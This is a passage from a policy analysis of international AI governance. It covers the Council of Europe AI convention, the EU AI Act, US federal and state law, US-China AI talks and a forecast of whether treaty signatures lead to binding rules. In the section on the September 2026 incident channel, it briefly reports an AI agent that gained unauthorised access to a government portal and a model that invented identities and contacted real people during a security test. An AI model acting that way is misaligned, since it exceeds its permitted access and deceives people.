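Norway's declaration is the shortest and the broadest. In it, Norway commits to applying Chapters II to VI, which contain nearly all the substantive duties, to "activities of private actors" without qualification. But those chapters require governments to adopt or maintain measures, so a Norwegian company's duties would still have to come from Norwegian law.

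The EU's declaration covers companies that place AI systems on the European market, make them available or use them there, but it does not mention developing them. A company that trained a model in Paris and kept it in the laboratory would be outside the declaration, and probably outside the AI Act too, which exempts research before release.

Ukraine has not named its measures. Odessa Journal, a Ukrainian news site, reported at the time of signing that the convention emphasised voluntary implementation in the private sector and did not directly regulate business. That fairly describes the option Ukraine chose, though Norway's option goes further.

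The other 18 signatories can wait until they ratify to make this choice. A party may also amend its declaration at any time, so a future Norwegian government could switch to Ukraine's formula without leaving the convention. That would probably attract much less attention than withdrawing.

### The missing ratifications

The EU ratified the convention at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău, Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026). Albania signed a month later, becoming the twenty-first signatory by the Council of Europe's (2026) count. Its signature is the latest change in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie*, a dated log of every signature and ratification.

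The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. It enters into force on the first day of the month after three months have passed since the fifth qualifying ratification. So even if four more signatories ratified in December 2026, it could not apply before 1 April 2027.

The EU's ratification would count towards the five required but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe members, since the EU is not a member. All 27 EU countries are members, but they will not supply any of the three. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) concludes that only the Union itself should join, because the convention overlaps so heavily with EU law. The three must therefore come from the other 19 members. Fifteen of those have signed, and Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye have not.

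The EU's member states could also join the convention later. The EU wants 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties, one for each member state. If it cannot get them, the European Commission is supposed to propose that the member states join. But the parties will agree the voting rules only after the convention enters into force, so this would come too late to help bring it into force.

The AI convention's wait to enter into force may not be unusual. The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime had the same threshold of five ratifications, including three from members. It opened for signature in November 2001 and entered into force two years and seven months later, in July 2004. By December 2026, two years and three months after it opened for signature, the AI convention had one ratification.

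The easiest candidates for ratification are small European countries. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein belong to the European Economic Area, which extends most EU market law to them, and the EU intends this to include the AI Act. Once they have adopted the Act, ratifying the convention would demand little more of them. If all three ratified, any one further ratification would bring the total to the required five. The convention could then enter into force without applying to the United States, home to leading AI developers.

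Chinese developers are even further from the convention's reach. China took no part in the negotiations, so it cannot sign. It could join only by invitation after the convention enters into force, and every existing party would have to agree.

Until then, the signatories owe only the interim obligation. The EU now falls under Article 18(b) of the Vienna Convention because it has consented to be bound by a treaty not yet in force. The other signatories fall under Article 18(a). The EU is not a party to the Vienna Convention, so the rule applies to it as customary international law.

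The convention states its object and purpose in Article 1, which carries that title, so lawyers will not have to argue about them for long. But the aim is so general that a single act could hardly defeat it. A government would have to do something like take away its courts' power to hear complaints about AI, and human rights law would already forbid much of that.

### The American signature

Joe Biden's administration signed the convention on the day it opened, four months before leaving office, but never sent it to the Senate. Donald Trump's administration has not cancelled the signature and does not appear to have said publicly what it intends to do with it.

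The Trump administration is generally hostile to international governance of AI. At a UN Security Council meeting in September 2025, the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". In January 2026, Trump ordered the government to leave 66 bodies and treaties, including the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's panel of advisers on constitutional law, but not the AI convention. Officials may have left the US signature in place because it has no practical effect, or because the review behind the order dealt with commitments already in force. Neither explanation suggests that the administration plans to ratify the convention.

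A later president could ask the Senate to approve the AI convention. The United States signed the cybercrime convention in November 2001 and ratified it in September 2006, so the Senate has approved a Council of Europe treaty on technology before. That treaty required little that American law did not already contain. A president could make the same argument for the AI convention by declaring that existing civil rights and consumer law, with voluntary pledges from companies, were "other appropriate measures" under its wording, and ask for no new statute. The Senate might well accept the treaty on those terms because it would impose no new costs on companies.

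### The AI Act and its delayed deadlines

Europe is the only place where a party has connected the convention to enforceable rules for developers, and those rules predate the convention and influenced it. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, over a year before the treaty talks began, and the EU adopted it in June 2024, nearly three months before signing the convention. According to the explanatory report, the negotiators took the Act into account when drafting the convention. When the EU signed the convention, Eunews quoted the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, celebrating that the Act "goes global".

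The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) finds that the Act already covers the convention's principles and obligations, usually in more detail. This made ratification easy. Szczepanski's *Council of Europe AI Convention* (2026) reports that the European Parliament's committees backed joining because it would leave the EU's own rules unchanged. The full Parliament consented on 11 March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

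Since 2 August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document their models, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer of such a model must also test it for serious dangers, reduce them, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

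These duties apply to American companies that sell in Europe. European regulators can therefore constrain an American developer more than the US government's signature on an AI treaty does.

The Act's rules on "high-risk" systems, which cover uses such as screening job applicants or judging who gets a loan, were due to apply from August 2026. In May 2026, the same month the EU ratified the convention, EU negotiators agreed to postpone most of them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as toys. The postponed rules are the ones closest to the convention's purpose, since they deal with discrimination and with people's ability to challenge decisions about them. The rules already in force for general-purpose models deal largely with safety, security and copyright.

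The postponement almost certainly did not breach the interim obligation, because the EU only moved a date and its data protection and equality laws stayed in place. But the delay shows that ratifying a treaty of this kind does little to restrain a legislature that wants to give companies more time.

EU ratification could still matter later. Under the EU's founding treaties, its international agreements rank above its ordinary legislation. Once the convention is in force, someone could ask the EU's Court of Justice to read the AI Act in line with it, or to strike down a future amendment that conflicts with it. The court strikes down laws for conflicting with an international agreement only when the agreement's terms are clear and unconditional, and few of the convention's terms are. The convention's main effect would probably be political, giving opponents of repealing the whole AI Act another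 argument.

### American law and the dispute over pre-emption

The United States has no general federal law on developing AI. Older statutes on discrimination, fraud and consumer protection apply to AI companies as they do to others. The most specific federal duty on developers of large models was to report on them to the government, under Biden's 2023 executive order. That duty was already in force when the United States signed the convention, four months before Biden left office, but the signature did not prevent Trump from removing it in January 2025.

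Some US states have gone further. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and may not punish employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. In 2025, New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which gives developers 72 hours to report incidents.

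Several large developers had already published safety plans, so the publication duty mainly stops them from abandoning the practice, but the incident reports are a new constraint. The convention played no visible part in either law. Gavin Newsom, California's governor, vetoed a stricter bill on 29 September 2024, 24 days after the United States signed the convention. SB 53 grew out of that veto and the report of an expert group that Newsom appointed afterwards.

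The federal government has tried to override state AI laws. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some of their federal broadband money. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a statute that would override many state AI laws.

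This campaign is hard to reconcile with the treaty. Article 33 lets a federal country limit its obligations in order to respect its states' powers. In return, the central government must pass the relevant provisions on to the states "with its favourable opinion" and encourage them to act. Trump's order instead singled out for criticism Colorado's 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination, which resembles the convention's article on equality more closely than anything in federal AI policy does.

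The United States has signed but not ratified the convention, so Article 33 does not bind it. Under the narrow tests, the campaign to limit the states' powers could not defeat the convention's object and purpose, because Congress can restore those powers and federal civil rights law still applies. On the broadest view, a critic could argue that it would, but no court could hear the case.

### Britain, Japan and Canada

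When Britain signed, its government said existing laws would be "enhanced" once the treaty was ratified and took effect. Britain has not ratified it. Separately, the government promised legislation for the developers of the most powerful models in the King's Speech of July 2024. Ministers repeatedly postponed the bill and had published no draft by early 2026. The government's AI Security Institute tests leading models, but companies give it access by agreement.

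Britain's Parliament loosened one relevant rule with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which lets companies make more decisions about people entirely by computer. The change probably fits the convention because people keep the right to an explanation and to human review. After the chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of real people, ministers promised in February 2026 to bring all AI chatbots under the country's online safety law. The scandal is enough to explain that decision without the treaty.

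Japan's cabinet sent parliament an AI bill in the same month that the country signed the convention, and the bill became law that May. An expert panel had been working on the policy since 2024, so the timing is weak evidence that the signature led to the law. The law sets no penalties. Companies are expected to cooperate with government measures, and officials can investigate and advise.

Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which would have regulated high-impact systems, died when Parliament's session ended on 6 January 2025. The government signed the convention five weeks later. Evan Solomon, appointed AI minister that spring, said the new government would put less emphasis on regulation. The signature did not predict binding rules on Canadian developers, at least for the following year.

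### Where a signature might yet create a duty

Microsoft and the Council of Europe (2026) signed a framework agreement to cooperate on human rights and AI. The agreement does not make Microsoft a party to the convention, which only states and the EU can join.

Norway has made the strongest promise to regulate private companies, but it could do so because it already expected to regulate them, which makes it a poor test of the convention's influence. As a member of the European Economic Area, it had reason to bring the EU's AI Act into Norwegian law regardless of the convention, and its government published a draft law to do so in June 2025.

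Switzerland is the better test because it belongs to neither the EU nor the European Economic Area and is not obliged to copy the AI Act. In February 2025 its government decided to ratify the convention and change Swiss law where necessary. It signed the convention the following month and told officials to prepare a draft law for public consultation by the end of 2026. The treaty is the stated reason for the legislation. If the Swiss parliament passes it, some companies will have a legal duty that they might not otherwise have had.

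The Swiss law is likely to be modest. The government wants sector-specific rules wherever possible, general rules only in areas central to fundamental rights, such as data protection, and voluntary industry measures alongside them. Parliament could weaken the draft, and opponents could force a referendum by collecting 50,000 signatures. Applicants for jobs, loans and insurance are the most likely to notice the law, and companies that use AI to judge them are the most likely to face new duties. A developer training a large model in Zurich would probably see little change before release.

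## AI pledges made without a treaty, before and after the 2025 change of US administration

Apart from the Council of Europe's convention, almost every international promise about AI is a political commitment, which any government can drop without notice. Joe Biden's administration made or led many of these commitments in 2023 and 2024. Donald Trump opposed much of Biden's AI policy when he took office on 20 January 2025, so the handover is a test of which promises survive. Trump ended the main federal duty on AI developers within hours. He kept Biden's testing institute under a new name, and he does not appear to have disowned Biden's pledge with China about nuclear weapons.

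### The 2023 executive order

Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the first international AI summit. Most of it instructed federal agencies, but one part used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence, to make developers report to the Commerce Department on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. They had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model's weights and what their safety tests had found. This was a real but light constraint on developers, because the order did not let officials stop a training run.

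Trump revoked the order on his first day, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. In September 2024, the Commerce Department had proposed a permanent regulation requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished the regulation by then. A finished regulation would have been harder to remove, although Congress could have overturned one issued so late with simple majorities. Three days after the revocation, Trump told officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend or rescind anything that obstructed American leadership in AI.

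Biden's rules for the government's own use of AI lasted better, though they required little of AI developers. In April 2025 the White House budget office replaced his instructions to agencies but kept the agencies' chief AI officers and minimum safeguards for the most sensitive uses.

Trump has also governed AI mostly through the executive branch. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) lists a June 2026 executive order on AI innovation and cybersecurity, and agreements in May with eight companies to put their systems on the military's classified networks. A later president could revoke the order as quickly as Trump revoked Biden's.

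### The AI Safety Institute

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute during that first summit and placed it in the Commerce Department's standards agency. The institute could not compel companies to do anything, but in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their models before and after release. Congress never passed a law to establish the institute, so the new administration could have closed it without a congressional vote.

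Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, complaining that earlier officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre kept the institute's voluntary agreements with AI developers and focused on the risks of cyberattacks and of biological and chemical weapons. Its job now also included opposing foreign rules that it considers burdensome to American companies. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both said they were still working with its testers.

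The institute probably survived because companies wanted it. In October 2024, more than 60 companies and other organisations had asked Congress to give it a permanent legal basis. A government test can reassure a company's customers, and a company that dislikes the terms can refuse to be tested. The institute's survival therefore shows that a new government may keep a service that developers find useful, but not that it would keep a limit on them.

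### Summit declarations and American refusals

Governments have held two series of AI summits since 2023, a general one that began at Bletchley Park in England and one on military AI that began in The Hague.

| Summit | Endorsements of the main text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 (military) | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes |
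| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No |
| Seoul, September 2024 (military) | About 60 | Yes | No |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 | No | Yes |
| A Coruña, February 2026 (military) | 35 | No | No |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Nearly 90 | Yes | Yes |

None of these pledges is binding. At Bletchley Park, governments recognised that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to cooperate on the risks and meet again. The Biden administration signed every text it was offered. Three weeks after Trump took office, Vice-President JD Vance told the Paris summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and the United States refused to sign a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. Britain also refused, partly because it found the text too vague on global governance.

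A year later the same administration endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which stressed voluntary cooperation and spreading AI's benefits. That same week the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. The administration was therefore not treating the declaration as a limit on its policy. The Paris text would not have limited American developers either, so the refusal to sign it probably had more to do with its language and the new administration's wish to show a break with its predecessor. Neither decision revealed much about what American companies would have to do.

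The United States also led the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, launched in The Hague in 2023. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by late 2024, but China and Russia had not. Endorsing states agree to have senior officials oversee the most consequential military uses of AI, to test systems thoroughly and to be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The first version also included human control over nuclear weapons, but the final version left that out.

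Trump's administration does not appear to have withdrawn the US endorsement of the Political Declaration, but it has done little to promote the declaration and declined to sign the text at A Coruña. Much of the declaration repeated existing American policy. A Pentagon directive from 2012, updated in 2023, already required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" in autonomous weapons. The directive matters more than the declaration to a company that sells such weapons, but a defence secretary can rewrite it.

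### Human control of nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, two months before leaving office, Biden met Xi Jinping in Lima, and they agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. According to GZERO Media, the agreement followed months of reported Chinese resistance to any nuclear arms talks. Both governments published the agreement in nearly the same words, so neither could easily deny it later.

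The Lima pledge changed nothing in practice for the United States. The Pentagon had already promised in its 2022 review of nuclear policy to keep a human in the loop, and an October 2024 memorandum from Biden barred the use of AI to get around existing launch procedures. China conceded more, because it had not made such a public declaration before. In December 2024, Congress wrote the principle into law as a statement of policy in the annual defence act.

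In May 2026 the South China Morning Post reported that Trump and Xi might discuss the 2024 understanding in more detail, so observers still regarded it as standing 16 months after Biden left office. This is the easiest kind of pledge for a new president to keep, because no president has a reason to announce that a machine may launch nuclear weapons. The understanding also places no limit on commercial AI.

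### The September 2026 channel for AI incidents

The Trump administration began talks with China on AI only in its second year. *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (Washington Examiner, July 2026) described the planned meeting as the first such dialogue under Trump. By then AI systems were causing incidents that one government might want to warn another about. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) mentions an OpenAI agent that gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal in June, and an Anthropic model that invented identities and contacted real people during a British security test.

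Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that American officials announced plans for an incident line before the leaders met, but that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Each government then published its own list of outcomes. The American wording below comes from the White House statement as quoted by ChinaTechNews, and the Chinese wording comes from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

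| Point | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Subject of the talks | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Incidents | Agreed to set up a communication channel for "SI incidents" | Agree to set up a communication channel for "AI incidents" |

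The two lists match on substance, which is good evidence that the governments did agree to create a channel. Their accounts differ on what to call the technology. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American choice of term, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). The word itself hardly matters, but the White House reported a joint decision where China described an American one.

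In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same report recalls that when Trump agreed to the channel in September, he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. A week after Bessent's speech, public statements still did not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*.

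The nuclear hotline between Washington and Moscow began with a much firmer agreement, a memorandum the two governments signed in June 1963 that specified the equipment, cable route and terminals. The line opened that August and has stayed in use under every president since. China and the United States already have military hotlines, but these have worked badly in a crisis. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

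The AI channel has a further weakness. A government can warn another only about incidents it knows of, and most will happen inside companies. California law requires developers to report incidents, but no general federal law does. If Washington wanted the channel to work, it would have a reason to create a federal reporting duty, which would constrain developers. Neither government has announced such a duty as part of the agreement.

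### The November 2026 understanding on military decisions

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing at least two different promises. He said humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, which would cover a drone choosing where to fly. He also said "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", which would cover far less.

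The Chinese account contains neither promise. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate more about AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The article presents this as Xi's own view and does not mention military decisions. Xi had taken the same position at the White House in September, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump warned at the Shenzhen talks that regulation could hamper innovation.

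The November understanding is therefore broader than the Lima pledge but much less certain. Both governments put the same sentence in writing in 2024, whereas in 2026 Bessent described an agreement in an interview and China published a general principle that it had held for months. The leaders may well have agreed in private, but after September's dispute over terminology, Bessent's account alone is weak evidence of what China accepted.

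Nine days after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The hardest word to define is "involved", because an officer who takes a minute to approve a thousand targets picked by software has been involved. Neither country could check the other, because outsiders cannot see how much of a strike the software planned.

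The understanding could still affect developers through military contracts. The Pentagon could require the companies on its classified networks to build in a step requiring a person to approve an attack, and China's armed forces could require the same of their suppliers. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could put the understanding in writing.

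### A pledge that protects developers

Four days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States and eight other governments agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply chains exposed to risks involving China. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* summarises the Financial Times report on the agreement. The agreement resembles Pax Silica, a declaration on AI supply chains that the United States and several allies signed in December 2025.

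Agreements like these help AI developers by making chips and other supplies more secure. They may restrict what suppliers can sell to China, but they do not limit how a company in the nine countries trains or releases a model. If they work, those companies will probably have more computing power. This agreement therefore does not belong in a count of AI agreements used to estimate how tightly governments regulate developers. It is likely to last, because companies have good reason to defend it and members of both American parties want to compete with China.

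### Whether companies kept their own promises

The Biden administration also obtained promises directly from companies. In July 2023 seven of them, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight commitments at the White House, and nine more companies joined later. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities before release, protecting unreleased weights and helping users recognise AI-generated content. The companies intended them to last until regulations on the same subjects came into force, so the commitments did not depend on who was president.

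*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies using only what they had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. A company might guard its weights well without describing how, so the scores measure how much of each promise an outsider could check. They do not show whether behaviour changed when Trump took office.

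In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more specific promise, and four more joined later. Each company would publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, identifying the risks it considered intolerable, and would not develop or release a model if it could not control those risks. By late 2025, 12 of the 20 had published a framework, some of them late. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, met the deadline only with a draft.

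Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, graded those 12 frameworks against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practice from every other framework would have scored 52%. The criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power and set a higher standard than the companies accepted in Seoul, so a low score does not prove that a company broke its promise. But the researchers also found that companies generally did not specify when they would pause development, which was a major part of the Seoul commitment.

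Companies have since loosened some of these frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise not to train more capable models unless it already had adequate protections, arguing that stopping alone would achieve little if competitors continued. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without the usual safety report, which it published weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitment, but they had no way to penalize it.

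Competition explains these retreats better than the change of president does. A promise to stop at a certain level of danger is easy to keep while no model is near it, but harder once a rival might get there first. The White House and Seoul commitments gave a company that kept its word no protection against a competitor that did not.

### Why some pledges lasted

The promises that survived January 2025 required little or nothing of AI developers, and Trump immediately revoked the one that bound them. This makes it hard to tell how much the promises' legal form mattered. Trump might have kept an executive order that favoured AI companies, and a treaty that restricted them might have stayed unratified in the Senate until a new president cancelled the signature.

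California's 2025 law on frontier AI is a better comparison because it applies from the same training threshold as Biden's order. Trump ended the federal duty by signing an order, but ending California's would take a court ruling, an act of Congress or a vote of the state legislature. The California law also made part of the Seoul commitment legally binding. A company may still weaken its safety plan, but the state can seek a fine if the company doesn't follow the plan it has published.

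Political commitments without a statute have lasted when officials had a continuing job to do, as at the renamed institute, or when the promise matched what the government already wanted, as in Lima. The September channel could last for the first reason if both governments appoint staff and test it regularly. The November understanding has no staff or agreed text, and a television interview may be the only record of it when the next American president takes office in January 2029.

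## Estimating what a signature on an AI treaty predicts

The predictive value of a signature on an AI treaty is the chance that a country constrains its AI developers if it signs, minus the chance for a similar country that does not sign. If 30% of signatories and 20% of comparable non-signatories constrain their developers, the predictive value is 10 percentage points. A country counts as constraining its developers if, on a chosen date, its leading AI developers face an enforceable rule in its own law of the kind the treaty calls for.

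### Countries that already regulate AI

Let *p* be the chance of a constraint before anyone knows whether the country will sign, *a* the chance that it signs if a constraint is coming, and *b* the chance that it signs if none is. Bayes' rule then gives the chance of a constraint after a signature as *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*). The table shows this chance for three imaginary countries.

| Country | *p* | *a* | *b* | Chance if it signs | Chance if it does not | Predictive value |
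|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI law, signs selectively | 20% | 80% | 40% | 33% | 8% | 26 points |
| No AI law, signs almost anything | 20% | 80% | 75% | 21% | 17% | 4 points |
| AI law already in force | 95% | 80% | 70% | 96% | 93% | 3 points |

We learn little from the signature of a country that already has an AI law, because it will very probably constrain its developers whether it signs or not. It also gives up almost nothing by signing, and would probably sign even if its parliament were about to weaken the law. For example, the EU signed the Council of Europe's AI convention three months after it adopted the AI Act.

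### The five links

For a country without such a law, five steps must follow a signature: ratification, entry into force, a law that binds leading developers, enforcement of that law, and survival of the next change of government. Multiplying the probabilities of these steps, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened, gives *T*, the chance that the treaty produces a constraint.

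The country might also constrain its developers for other reasons, with a chance of *D*. If the two routes are independent, the chance that at least one leads to constraints is *T* + *D* − *TD*. Subtracting *D* gives the signature's predictive value, *T*(1 − *D*), which is at most 1 − *D*. This estimate is too low if signing also reveals that the government was keener to regulate than outsiders thought.

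The probabilities in the next three tables are estimates made for this forecast, not figures taken from sources. The last column of each table gives the evidence behind them. All three cases concern the rules that will apply on 31 December 2032, so the forecast covers only one US presidential handover, in January 2029. The ranges are wide because one end of each combines all the pessimistic numbers and the other combines all the optimistic ones.

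### The American signature on the Council of Europe convention

| Link | Estimate (range) | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Signature still stands after January 2029 | 90% (80–97%) | Donald Trump cancelled two other signatures but has left this one alone |
| Ratification | 6% (2–12%) | No president has sent the convention to the Senate |
| Entry into force | 90% (80–97%) | Only the EU has ratified, but several small European countries could easily follow |
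| Law that binds leading developers | 10% (3–20%) | The convention accepts existing law and voluntary measures |
| Enforcement | 70% (50–85%) | American rules under the Chemical Weapons Convention came more than two years late |

Ratification before 2029 is very unlikely because Trump still opposes global rules on AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The 6% estimate therefore depends on the next president. It assumes a 50% chance that the winner of the 2028 election is sympathetic, a 25% chance that a sympathetic president sends the convention to the Senate, and a 45% chance that the Senate then approves it in time. The last figure is slightly below Barack Obama's 55% success rate with the treaties he submitted.

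The product is 0.90 × 0.06 × 0.90 × 0.10 × 0.70, or 0.34%, about one chance in 300. The range is 0.02% to 1.9%.

California's SB 53 already binds large developers. There is perhaps an 80% chance (60–90%) that it or a federal replacement will still apply at the end of 2032, since Congress has not overridden state AI laws, though the White House still wants it to. Multiplying 0.34% by the 20% chance that neither will apply gives the signature a predictive value of less than a tenth of a percentage point. Even the optimistic end of the range gives only 0.8 percentage points. Learning of the American signature in September 2024 was therefore no reason to change any expectation about American developers.

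### Switzerland's signature on the same convention

| Link | Estimate (range) | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ratification | 85% (70–95%) | The government decided to ratify before it signed, but voters could force a referendum |
| Entry into force | 93% (85–98%) | As above, with Switzerland's own ratification counting towards the total |
| Law that binds leading developers | 25% (10–45%) | The government wants rules for particular sectors, plus voluntary industry measures |
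| Enforcement | 80% (60–90%) | Only 35% of parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention had full laws after nine years, but rich countries did better |
| Survival of a change of government | 95% (90–98%) | The main parties share the Swiss government, and states rarely leave treaties |

The product is 15% (3–37%). Switzerland would perhaps have had a 15% chance (10–30%) of setting binding limits on leading developers without signing, because Swiss law often follows that of the EU, its largest trading partner. Reducing the product by that proportion gives a predictive value of 13 percentage points (2–33).

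The forecast would be much more favourable if it also counted new duties on Swiss companies that use AI but don't develop it, such as banks and recruitment firms.

Norway's signature has less predictive value than Switzerland's because Norway was likely to adopt the AI Act anyway. Without the convention, the chance of a constraint on its AI developers was about 95%, so the signature could have added at most about 5 percentage points.

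### A US-China treaty signed in 2027

Suppose Trump and Xi Jinping sign a treaty in mid-2027 that caps training compute and requires each country to enforce the cap on its companies. Trump cannot run again, so the United States will have a new president 18 months later.

| Link | Estimate (range) | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| American ratification | 30% (10–55%) | The Senate has left SALT II and the nuclear test ban unratified, but usually finds it easier to approve arms treaties from Republican presidents |
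| Chinese ratification and entry into force | 90% (80–97%) | China's legislature would not resist its leaders |
| Law that binds American developers | 75% (50–90%) | The treaty would be about developers, but Congress took 18 months to pass the chemical weapons law after ratification |
| Enforcement | 70% (50–85%) | The same law's regulations took another 14 months |
| Survival of the January 2029 handover | 80% (60–93%) | An opposition president might withdraw, though a statute makes that harder |

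Ratification could be quick. The Senate approved the INF Treaty on medium-range missiles less than six months after Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed it. But a treaty that capped the growth of the country's most valuable companies would meet opposition that the INF Treaty did not face. About two-thirds of the 30% falls before the handover, because a new president has less reason to spend political effort on a predecessor's treaty.

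The product is 11%, with a range of 1% to 38%. Congress has perhaps a 3% chance (1–10%) of capping training compute without any treaty, which leaves a predictive value of 11 points. This is close to the Swiss figure, but the constraint would be much heavier, because a cap would stop companies from training models they would otherwise build.

The last three links work differently for Chinese developers. The party could order companies to comply within weeks, so the estimate for the law is 95%. The estimate for enforcement is about 75%, because a government that wants to cheat can exempt its own favoured laboratory. American withdrawal would probably end Chinese compliance as well, so survival stays at 80%. Multiplying all the links gives 15%.

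### Which link matters most

Halving the probability of any one link halves the result, so in that sense the links matter equally. But some have much more room to improve than others, and making those certain would raise the result more.

| Case | Chance that the treaty constrains developers | Weakest link | Chance if that link were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Council of Europe convention | 0.3% | Ratification | 6% |
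| Switzerland, same convention | 15% | Law that binds leading developers | 60% |
| US-China treaty, American developers | 11% | American ratification | 38% |

American ratification of the Council of Europe convention would do little to limit AI developers, because the convention demands little of private companies. Campaigners who put all their effort into the Senate vote could win it without getting any new rule. If the United States both ratified the convention and passed a law binding developers, the chance of real limits would be 57%.

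Multiplying the links' probabilities goes wrong when someone estimates each link without considering whether the others held. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI seriously frightens both American parties by 2028, perhaps after a bad accident, and that each of the five links for the US-China treaty then has a 90% chance. In the other 70% of futures, ratification has a 4% chance, and the remaining links also have lower chances, set so that each link's average across all futures matches the table. The treaty then constrains American developers in 19% of futures, rather than the 11% that comes from multiplying the averages. Nearly all of those successes occur in the futures where fear of AI makes every link more likely.

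So 11% is probably too low for the US-China treaty, and around 15% is more reasonable. But the same fear might also lead Congress to limit developers without a treaty, so the signature's predictive value would rise by less than the estimate does.

For the Council of Europe convention, the correlation between Senate approval and real limits is negative. The versions most likely to pass the Senate need no new law, and they are the least likely to constrain anyone. Someone who estimated the chances of Senate approval and of a new law separately might give the law a 30% chance and get a result three times too high.

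### What forecasters have predicted

Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast public events, has one question on when the United States and China will sign an AI treaty (*Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*) and another on when they will be bound by one (*Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty*).

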